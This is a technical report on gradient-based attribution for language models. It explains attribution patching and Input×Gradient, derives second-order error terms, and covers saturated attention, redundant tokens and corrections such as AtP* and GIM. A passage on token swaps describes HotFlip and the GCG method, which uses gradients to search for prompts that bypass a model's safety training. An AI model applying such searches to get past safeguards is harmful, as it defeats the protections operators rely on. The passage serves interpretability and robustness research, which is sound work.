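# Local linear approximation in gradient-based attribution for language models: how errors grow with depth and why irrelevant tokens score highly

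## What gradient attribution computes

A language model takes a text prompt and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Attribution methods divide the credit for one of those scores among the parts of the prompt or the internal parts of the network, giving each part a number called its attribution score. Prompt writers use attribution scores to find which words most influence an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, use them to locate the few parts of a large model that carry out a given task.

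Gradient-based methods need little compute to produce attribution scores. They take the derivative of the output with respect to every part at once and treat the network as linear near the given prompt. Because networks are not linear, a score used to estimate the effect of a real change has some error. The size of that error, and the quantity being misestimated, depend on which score is used.

### Inside a transformer

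Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still often use, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers.

Each position in the prompt has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

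Attention moves information from one position to another. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The head multiplies this output by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

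The feed-forward part of a layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (called a neuron) through a curved function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalisation steps come before the attention and feed-forward parts, and again before the output. The common version, LayerNorm, shifts and rescales the vector to give its entries mean zero and standard deviation one. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A last softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

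Most of this computation is addition and matrix multiplication, which are linear. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* lists five main exceptions: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation function, the multiplication of values by attention weights, LayerNorm and the final softmax. Any error in a linear approximation of the network has to come from these.

### The gradient and the first-order estimate

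An attribution method explains a single output number, $f$. This may be the logit of the answer token or, when there are two possible answers, the difference between their logits. Nanda prefers the difference, partly because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream.

Let $a$ be any vector inside the computation: a token's embedding, the output of an attention head, a set of neurons. Hold everything else that feeds the computation fixed and $f$ becomes a function of $a$ alone. Its gradient $\nabla_a f$ is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each entry of $a$. Each derivative gives the rate at which $f$ changes as that entry changes. The first-order Taylor expansion uses the gradient to predict what happens when $a$ moves by some amount $\delta$:

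$$f(a+\delta) \approx f(a) + \nabla_a f \cdot \delta$$

The product $\nabla_a f \cdot \delta$ is the first-order estimate of how much $f$ changes when $\delta$ is added to $a$. The finite effect is $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$, which one gets by adding $\delta$ and running the model again. The two agree for every $\delta$ if $f$ is linear; otherwise they may differ, and the difference is the remainder.

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes these gradients. It applies the chain rule backwards from the output, and one backward pass yields the derivatives with respect to every embedding and internal activation. The chain rule is exact, so apart from rounding, a gradient taken through eighty layers is as correct as one taken through two. Any other error that depth introduces comes from multiplying the gradient by a finite change and treating the product as the actual effect of that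 change.

### Three scores from one backward pass

The gradient norm is the simplest score for an input token. With $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$,

$$\text{GradNorm}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert$$

The largest change in $f$ that a very small step from $x_i$ can cause is the step's length times the gradient norm. The score has no sign and doesn't compare the token with a replacement.

Input×Gradient takes the dot product of the embedding with its gradient:

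$$\text{Input×Gradient}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$$

It can be positive or negative, and it depends on the size and direction of the embedding as well as on the gradient.

Attribution patching began as a faster substitute for activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching. In Nanda's running example, GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct completion is "John". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal activation with its value from the other prompt, runs the rest of the computation, and measures the change in the difference between the two names' logits. If replacing one head's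 output is enough to flip the answer, that head carries the information about who gave the bag.

This can go in either direction. Nanda mostly copies activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, which finds parts that suffice to restore an answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, copy from the reference prompt into the clean one, which finds parts that the answer needs. Write $a$ for the activation on the prompt that the model is running and $a'$ for its value on the other prompt. Activation patching measures

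$$\Delta = f(a') - f(a)$$

and attribution patching estimates it by

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a f$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same pair of definitions, with $\delta$ for $a' - a$.

Estimating the effects takes far less computation than measuring them with activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neurons in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for a much smaller job, patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. Because the estimates are linear, the scores of the heads in one layer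 sum to the score of that layer's attention output. Scores do not sum this way across layers, because what a later head computes depends on earlier ones. Both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues treat the estimates as a filter, to be followed by activation patching on the highest-scoring components.

Input×Gradient and attribution patching look like different inventions, but they are one formula. Let $r$ be whatever value replaces $a$:

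$$\hat{\Delta}(r) = (r - a) \cdot \nabla_a f$$

If $r$ is the activation from another prompt, the result is attribution patching. If $a$ is a token's embedding and $r$ is the zero vector, the result is $-x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$, which is Input×Gradient with its sign reversed. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda multiplied attention weights by their gradients and described the product as a linear approximation to setting those weights to zero. A reader commented on the forum copy that this approximation needs a minus sign. Nanda agreed and said he had chosen the sign as a convention so that positive scores would mean "important".

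Input×Gradient therefore has a built-in replacement value, although its users don't have to choose one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the all-zeros vector as the fixed reference in many gradient implementations, and they argue that every attribution method involves such choices. In an image, zero may correspond to a black or average-grey pixel, but a zero embedding generally corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Zeroing an embedding also differs from deleting the token, which shortens the prompt and moves every later token to an earlier position.

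### A linear model with three tokens

Suppose a toy model scores the sentiment of the phrase "a dull film". Each embedding has two entries, each position has its own weight vector $w_i$, and the score is

$$f = 1 + w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2 + w_3 \cdot x_3$$

The gradient at each position is $w_i$, whatever the input. With the numbers below, $f = 1 + 0 - 3 + 1 = -1$.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Input×Gradient | Change in $f$ with a zero embedding | Change in $f$ with another token |
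|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2, for "this" at (1, 1) |
| dull | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | −3 | +3 | +5, for "fine" at (−1, −1) |
| film | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | −1 | +1, for "meal" at (2, 2) |

Swapping "dull" for "fine" moves the embedding by (−3, −2), and the dot product of this change with the gradient (−1, −1) is 5. Running the model again gives $1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4$, which is 5 more than before. The first-order estimate also equals the finite effect for every other entry in the last two columns, because the function is linear.

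Yet the gradient norm ranks "a" first, while Input×Gradient gives it a score of zero. The embedding of "a" is at a right angle to its gradient, so removing the token doesn't change the model's score, but a small step along the gradient would change it quickly. This model has no linearisation error, so the linear approximation can't be why "a" ranks first.

Whether a token is irrelevant can also depend on what replaces it. In the last column, the word "a" is irrelevant when compared with a zero embedding, but it makes a difference of 2 points when compared with "this", which is larger in absolute size than the effect of swapping the noun.

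### Sensitivity and replacement

Someone reading an attribution score may want to know how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a token, or how the output would change if the token were removed or replaced. In practice, people often ask the second question but compute something closer to an answer to the first.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses $F(t)$ to denote the output as $t$ moves a component from its value on one prompt ($t = 0$) to its value on another ($t = 1$). The finite effect is $F(1) - F(0)$. Attribution patching computes $F'(0)$, the exact slope at the starting point. This equals the finite effect only if the slope stays constant between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, or if its variations cancel out.

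For input tokens, the small change is also somewhat artificial. The model never receives an embedding one-thousandth of the way from "dull" to "fine", because no such token exists. Nanda expected attribution patching to work "terribly" at the embedding because he doubted that embeddings have anything like a continuous structure. He labelled this as speculation with limited empirical backing, but it concerns the place where Input×Gradient is normally applied to text.

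Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between attribution and causal effect. A causal effect is what follows when someone intervenes on a feature, whereas gradient methods compute quantities relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under further assumptions. For the network itself, one can at least run the intervention and compare the results. Activation patching can therefore be used to check attribution patching, but the gradient norm can't be checked this way because it does not predict the result of any particular replacement.

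### From image maps to the claim about depth

The linear argument came to text from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a classifier that scores an image as $w^T I + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Their network was highly non-linear, so they replaced it with its first-order Taylor expansion around the given image and used the derivative in place of $w$. They scored each pixel by its largest absolute derivative across the colour channels. They also interpreted these scores as sensitivity, with high-scoring pixels being those that need to change least to affect the class score most, and credited a similar earlier technique to Baehrens and colleagues (2010). The resulting saliency maps helped find objects. With no training on object locations, the method reached a top-5 error of 46.4%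 in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the same expansion to word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* and took the absolute value of the derivative for each embedding dimension. The lecture notes *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) repeat the pixel interpretation with words in place of pixels.

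Both problems in this report already appear in Li and colleagues' examples, which come from small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. On "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the simplest of their networks gave high scores to words that have nothing to do with sentiment. Li and colleagues thought this network was poor at filtering out irrelevant information. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the scores fell almost entirely on the second clause, even though the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and classified the second clause alone as positive. Here they blamed the method, writing that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not suffice in highly non-linear cases. Odd-looking scores can have either cause, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

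Researchers later extended gradient attribution from inputs to internal components. Kramár and colleagues trace the Taylor estimate for components to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Nanda worked on it at Anthropic in early 2022 and published the work in 2023, which is why papers cite it under different years. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Sharkey and colleagues (2025) list the accuracy of the approximation as an open problem.

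Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and Wang above) state the claim about depth most clearly in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hid a short message in long stretches of unrelated text and found that attribution methods assigned much of the score to the unrelated text. In their review of earlier work, they write that gradient-based methods mostly rely on "local linear approximations, potentially accumulating errors in deeply stacked transformer layers". These methods include the gradient norm, Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through the network under rules meant to conserve its total. They mention the accumulation of errors only in passing and do not measure it. Nanda had similarly guessed that attribution patching becomes less reliable the further a component is from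 the point where one measures the output.

The claim that errors accumulate through the layers is separate from the claim that this accumulation makes irrelevant tokens score highly, though it is easy to combine this remark with the experiment and conclude both. The first claim concerns the gap between first-order estimates and finite effects, and one can test it by patching components at different depths and comparing the measured effects with the estimates. The second also requires the error to fall on irrelevant tokens in particular and the score to estimate a finite effect, which the gradient norm does not.

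## What a first-order estimate leaves out

The error in a first-order estimate comes from changes in the slope over a step. Second derivatives measure these changes and give a formula for the error.

### The remainder for one replaced vector

Replace a vector $a$ inside the model with $a+\delta$, and let $F(t) = f(a+t\delta)$ again be the output a fraction $t$ of the way there. The finite effect is the sum of all the slopes along the path:

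$$F(1)-F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(t)\,dt$$

The first-order estimate uses the initial slope $F'(0)$ for the whole path. By the time the replacement reaches $t$, the slope has changed by $\int_0^t F''(u)\,du$. Adding up these changes over the path gives the remainder:

$$R = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,F''(t)\,dt$$

The factor $1-t$ appears because a change of slope at $t$ affects only the rest of the path. A change early in the step therefore causes more error than an equal change near the end.

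The chain rule turns $F''$ into a statement about the model:

$$F''(t) = \delta^\top H(a+t\delta)\,\delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the derivative with respect to entry $i$ of the vector changes as entry $j$ changes. For an embedding in GPT-2 Small, $H$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix. The quadratic form $\delta^\top H\delta$ combines these entries into one number, the curvature of $f$ along the step.

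If the curvature stays constant along the path, it comes out of the integral. Since $\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12$, the remainder is then half the quadratic form. If the curvature varies, there is a further term $\Phi$:

$$R = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian at the starting point $a$. The constant $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change, so after moving a distance $t\lVert\delta\rVert$, it differs from $H$ by at most $L_3 t\lVert\delta\rVert$. Substituting this bound into the integral gives the factor $\lVert\delta\rVert^3$, and the 6 comes from $\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac16$.

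Zhang and Wang use the formula in this form. To check the cubic bound, they estimated $L_3$ by probing the Hessian at three points along each step. The bound held for 82% of the component-prompt pairs they tried in GPT-2 and for 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, which may be why the bound sometimes failed. When it held, it was usually loose, with median slack factors of 3.4 in GPT-2 and 7.6 in Gemma-2-2B.

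The error can also be written without a cubic term. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) write it as $\tfrac12|\delta^\top H(\xi)\,\delta|$, where $\xi$ is some point on the path. This is exact for a smooth function, but the location of $\xi$ is unknown, so the formula is more useful for bounding the error than for computing it.

Doubling the step doubles the first-order estimate, but it multiplies the quadratic term by four and the cubic bound by eight. For small steps, the error therefore grows with the square of the step, so halving the step roughly halves the error as a share of the estimate.

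### A saturated attention weight

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two keys with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. The softmax weight on the first key is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}} = \sigma(s), \qquad s = s_1-s_2$$

The first key's weight is a sigmoid function of the gap $s$ between the two scores. At $s=4$ the weight is 0.982. Replacing the first key's token with one that scores the same as the second key lowers $s$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the true change is $0.5-0.982=-0.482$.

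The derivatives of the sigmoid are $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and $\sigma''=\sigma'(1-2\sigma)$. At $s=4$,

$$\sigma'(4) = 0.98201 \times 0.01799 = 0.01766$$

$$\sigma''(4) = 0.01766 \times (1-1.96403) = -0.01703$$

With a step of $-4$, the first-order estimate is $0.01766\times(-4) = -0.071$. The quadratic term adds $\tfrac12\times(-0.01703)\times 16 = -0.136$, so the second-order estimate is $-0.207$.

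The estimate improves if one divides the step in two and computes both derivatives again halfway, at $s=2$, where $\sigma'=0.10499$ and $\sigma''=-0.07996$:

$$4 \to 2:\quad 0.01766\times(-2) + \tfrac12\times(-0.01703)\times 4 = -0.0353-0.0341 = -0.069$$

$$2 \to 0:\quad 0.10499\times(-2) + \tfrac12\times(-0.07996)\times 4 = -0.2100-0.1599 = -0.370$$

The two halves sum to $-0.439$. This is the two-step case of a correction that Zhang and Wang apply to language models. With $K$ equal steps, their bound on the remaining error falls by a factor of $K^2$. Here the error falls from 0.275 to 0.043, somewhat more than the bound's factor of four.

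The first-order estimate misses 85% of the true change because the sigmoid is saturated at $s=4$. The weight is already close to its maximum of 1, so a small change in the score barely moves it, while a large drop in the score takes it down the steep part of the curve. The error is smaller for shorter steps from the same point:

| $s$ falls from 4 to | True change | First-order estimate | Remainder | Quadratic term | Share of true change missed |
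|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −0.0113 | −0.0088 | −0.0025 | −0.0021 | 22% |
| 3 | −0.0294 | −0.0177 | −0.0118 | −0.0085 | 40% |
| 2 | −0.1012 | −0.0353 | −0.0659 | −0.0341 | 65% |
| 0 | −0.4820 | −0.0707 | −0.4114 | −0.1362 | 85% |

Each doubling of the step multiplies the remainder by between 4.7 and 6.2. The factor would be close to four for very small steps, but at these step sizes the higher-order terms also matter. The quadratic term accounts for most of the remainder in the top row but only a third of it in the bottom row.

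Saturation shrinks the second derivative as well as the first. If the score gap $s$ falls from 8 to 0, the true change is $-0.500$, but the first-order estimate is $-0.003$ and the second-order estimate is $-0.013$. Both derivatives are about 0.0003 in size at $s=8$, so they give little indication of the steeper drop at smaller gaps.

The error also depends on the direction of the replacement. When $s$ goes from 0 to 4, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the first-order estimate is $+1$. This would raise the attention weight from 0.5 to 1.5, but attention weights cannot exceed 1. The estimate is about twice the true change of $+0.482$, whereas in the other direction it was almost seven times too small. Adding the quadratic term doesn't change the estimate, because $\sigma''(0)=0$. Attribution patching can therefore give quite different scores for the same pair of prompts, depending on which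 prompt is used to compute the gradient.

### When the estimate is exact

If the Hessian is zero along the whole step, there is no remainder. This is always true of a linear function, such as the three-token sentiment model above. It can also be true of a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The input space of such a network divides into regions within which no ReLU switches on or off. Within each region, the network is a chain of linear maps with added constants, so the first-order estimate is exact for any step that stays in that region, however long.

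Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the limits of gradients with one ReLU:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$$

At the point $(0,0)$ the ReLU is off, so $f$ and both gradients are zero. Raising $x_1$ to 1.9 has no effect, as the gradient predicts. Raising it to 2.1 turns the ReLU on and gives $f=0.1$, while the first-order estimate is still zero.

The estimate can also be too large in magnitude for the same function. At $(2,1)$, $f=1$ and both gradients are 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero moves the input to the edge of the region, and the estimate of $-1$ is exact. Setting $x_1$ to zero moves the input past the edge, where the estimate is $-2$ but the true change is $-1$, because $f$ cannot fall below zero.

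These errors stay at zero up to the edge of the region and then grow in proportion to the distance beyond it. They do not grow with the square of the step, because that rule assumes a smooth function and this one has a corner. Pramanik and colleagues use the example to motivate a method that includes second derivatives, but the Hessian at $(0,0)$ is also zero, so a correction based on it would add nothing. Their smooth example, $\log(1+e^z)$, has a similar limitation, because its first derivative, $\sigma(z)$, and its second, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, are both tiny and nearly equal when $z$ is far below zero.

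Current transformers are not piecewise linear, because softmax, normalisation and common activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU are curved. Zhang and Wang point out that these functions are smooth enough for the remainder formula, except that normalisation causes problems when a vector's entries have almost no variance. We should therefore generally expect the estimate to be approximate for a transformer, though it can still be very good when the step is short or has little curvature along it.

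### Changing several tokens together

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose that a prompt contains the same fact twice and the model needs to read it only once. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when the two mentions are present and 0 when they are absent, and let

$$f = \min(1,\; x_1+x_2)$$

When both mentions are present, $x_1+x_2=2$ and $f$ is capped at 1. A small change in either input leaves the sum above the cap, so both gradients are zero.

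| Change | Finite effect | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove token 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both | −1 | 0 |

The estimate is right for removing either token alone but wrong for removing both. The linear approximation doesn't cause the zeros in the first two rows, since rerunning the model with either token removed also gives zero. Sharing the credit between redundant tokens requires testing them together or using a method that does something equivalent.

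A zero gradient at a saturated input is a fault of the approximation if one token causes the saturation. For the same function at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, both gradients are again zero, but removing token 1 now lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. Token 1's zero score violates sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey list among the usual axioms for attribution and which requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction.

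To see how redundancy enters the remainder formula, replace the capped function with a smooth one that has the same value for every combination of present and absent tokens:

$$g = x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

The gradient of $g$ is $(1-x_2,\; 1-x_1)$, which is zero when both tokens are present. Its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Removing token 1 alone means $\delta=(-1,0)$, and the quadratic form is zero. Removing both means $\delta=(-1,-1)$, which gives

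$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta = \tfrac12(-1-1) = -1$$

The entire effect of removing both tokens comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which measure how the gradient at one token changes when the other changes.

For real embeddings, each token has a vector $\delta_i$ in place of a single number, and each entry of this small matrix becomes a block $H_{ij}$. When several tokens change together, the quadratic term splits into two sums:

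$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The first sum contains the curvature from changing each token alone, and the second contains the cross-token terms. Pramanik and colleagues prove that when one masks any set of tokens, the sum of their first-order estimates differs from the actual change in a target token's log-probability by half the absolute value of the full quadratic form at some point on the path, including the cross-token terms. They split the quadratic form this way in a later proof. They also note that the scores approximately sum to the joint effect only if the cross-token terms are small.

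Cross-token terms can also make the sum of the scores too large. Suppose an output depends on two tokens both being present, so $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is removed. When both are present, both gradients are 1, and the estimate correctly predicts that removing either token alone lowers $f$ by 1. The estimates for removing both sum to $-2$, but the true effect is only $-1$, because $f$ is already 0 after the first removal.

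A prompt of 100 tokens has 100 same-token blocks and 4,950 pairs of tokens that may interact. Zhang and Wang leave out such interaction terms when they correct scores for internal components, because the number of computations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. They note that the omission does not affect the ranking of components patched one at a time. It does affect estimates for components patched together and, by the same reasoning, estimates for deleting a long passage from a prompt.

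### A token swap is a large step

Replacing one token can move the model's input a long way. Two embeddings of length $\ell$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $\ell\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. This distance is $1.41\,\ell$ for unrelated tokens at right angles, which is longer than the step to a zero embedding, and $0.63\,\ell$ for tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the curvature is the same in both directions, the quadratic term is one-fifth as large for the similar token, but neither step is close to infinitesimal.

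Tokens are discrete, so researchers who want to make a small change to one have to swap it for a nearby token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) defines the minimal perturbation of a token as a swap with the vocabulary token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces the infinitesimal change with a swap to one of the nearest neighbours in embedding space. Both swaps change the embedding by a finite amount, so the first-order estimate has a remainder even for the smallest possible swap.

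Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, gave an early version of the first-order estimate for swapping tokens. They wanted to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters. Their network received each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another, so the estimated change in the loss $J$ is

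$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} = (e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_e J$$

The right-hand side is the same estimate in terms of the embeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$, because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix. This is also the formula for attribution patching, with another token's embedding as the replacement. One backward pass gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position.

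For attacks that changed several characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed a new gradient after each swap, so later estimates took account of earlier changes. This search fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. During adversarial training, where speed mattered more, they applied all the best swaps from a single gradient at once, ignoring any interaction between them. They describe the step-by-step search as the strictly stronger attack. Its success means the gradient can find harmful swaps, but they did not compare the estimated changes in loss with the true ones.

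A small edit can move a word's vector a long way. In one classifier that built each word's vector from its characters, changing "local" to "loral" gave a vector whose nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". Changing "past" to "pas!t" gave one whose nearest neighbours included "pasture" and "pastor". In both cases the original word was not among the five nearest.

Later methods try to compensate for errors in the estimate. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training, uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *GlitchMiner* (2024) argues that such methods rely on large samples to offset inaccurate predictions and overlook that a Taylor estimate is most accurate near its starting point. Its own search therefore stays close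 to the current token.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the GCG ranking on Gemma 2 2B. They looked for prompts that strongly activate a latent, one of the many directions into which a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's residual stream. For 50 latents, they took prompts from earlier searches and generated 64 token swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. They generated another 64 without the gradient, from words to which the model assigned high probability. They then ran the model to see which swaps raised the activation.

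Among the gradient-selected swaps, a token near the top of the ranking was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they occasionally included a very good swap. Among the swaps that the model suggested, many improvements came from tokens that the gradient had ranked in the middle or near the end. The tokens at the end of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did produce more improvements, so the ranking had some value as a coarse filter. They measured the activation of a latent inside the model, which may behave differently from the model's next-word loss.

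First-order estimates did better in an experiment on reasoning tokens. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, so they needed to know which tokens the answer depended on. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, they used eight solutions that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, had written for school maths problems. They scaled a token's residual stream vector towards zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Overall, the median fall was within about 10% of the linear prediction.

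This is surprisingly close for a step that can be as long as the vector itself. However, the median does not show how widely the individual errors varied, and overestimates and underestimates can balance around it. Zhao and colleagues also compared only the quarter of token and layer combinations with the largest true effects. This excludes cases where the estimated effect is high but the true effect is negligible, which are the errors that would make an irrelevant token look important.

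They also compared rankings by selecting the top 30% of tokens under the first-order estimate and under the exact intervention. The two selections shared 72% of their tokens, compared with the 30% expected by chance. For the top half, the overlap was 81%, compared with 50% by chance. The exact intervention would therefore have left out more than a quarter of the tokens that the first-order estimate placed in its top 30%.

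The two experiments also use the gradient differently. Zhao and colleagues shrink an existing vector, so each token has only one possible change. In a GCG search, the token at each position can be replaced by any other in the vocabulary, and most of these are far away in embedding space. Choosing the highest estimates from so many candidates tends to select those that are greatly overestimated, even if the typical estimate is reasonable.

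## How attention, normalisation and gating distort the gradient

These errors come from curvature in a few operations that every transformer layer repeats. Each operation causes a different kind of mismatch between the gradient and the effect of a real replacement. For example, gradient-based estimates tend to miss large effects in softmax and count them twice in multiplication.

### Saturated attention

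If we replace one key and keep the query and other keys fixed, the weight on that key is a sigmoid function of its score, however many other keys there are. The two-key example above, in which the gradient missed most of the change, therefore also applies to a head that attends over a thousand positions.

To see what this does to attribution scores, let $s_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $p_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j = \partial f/\partial p_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to the score as

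$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = p_j\sum_{k\neq j} p_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

Raising the score of position $j$ moves attention to it from the other positions in proportion to their weights, and each unit moved from position $k$ contributes $g_j-g_k$. If $p_j$ is close to 1, every other weight is close to zero, so the sum is too. If $p_j$ is close to zero, the factor $p_j$ in front of the sum makes the product small.

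Keys and queries affect the output only through the attention scores, so in a saturated head their gradients nearly vanish too. The gradient of the value vector at the attended position doesn't vanish, because it is multiplied by the attention weight $p_j$, which is close to 1. Gradient attribution can therefore credit the information that a saturated head copies while missing the query and key that determined where it copied from.

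Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open model. They used a clean prompt about which country Barcelona is in and a reference prompt about which country Beijing is in. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large measured effects, especially keys and queries. In many of these false negatives, patching the key or query substantially changed an attention weight.

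Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax and uses the gradient only for what follows. For a query, it combines the query from the reference prompt with the keys from the clean prompt to get the new weights $p'$. The estimate is then

$$\hat\Delta = (p'-p)\cdot\nabla_p f$$

In the two-key example, this estimate is exact if the output depends linearly on the attention weights. In a real model, any remaining error comes from the layers after the softmax.

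Correcting a key takes more computation than correcting a query, because a key affects the attention weights for queries at its own and all later positions. AtP\* adds up the estimated effects over all of these queries. Recomputing every softmax from scratch would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but changing one key leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged, which allows a faster update that takes time proportional to the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

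Kramár and colleagues measured the gain in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in order of their estimated effects and counted the forward passes needed to find the ones with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. They report the gains as curves and rank plots and give no single figure for the reduction in error.

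These results are good evidence that saturation hides important components, but they concern only rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not examine how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the true effects. They also did not examine how often components with little effect received high estimates, because their procedure catches these false positives when it patches the top candidates.

### Attention shared between similar tokens

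The sum in the formula can also vanish when a head attends to several positions that carry similar information, because the differences $g_j-g_k$ are then small. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

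As with the fact that appeared twice in the prompt, the gradient for each of the first two scores is correctly zero, even though the two positions matter together.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the gradients $g_j$ at those positions varied by less than 10% relative to their mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and they say they chose them only to get a countable set. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of ablating each alone.

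Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) is designed to estimate the joint effect. It runs the model forward as usual but changes the backward pass in three places, the first of which is the softmax. Before taking the derivative, GIM recomputes the attention weights with all attention scores divided by 2. This flattens the distribution, so positions with different values receive enough weight to keep the sum from vanishing.

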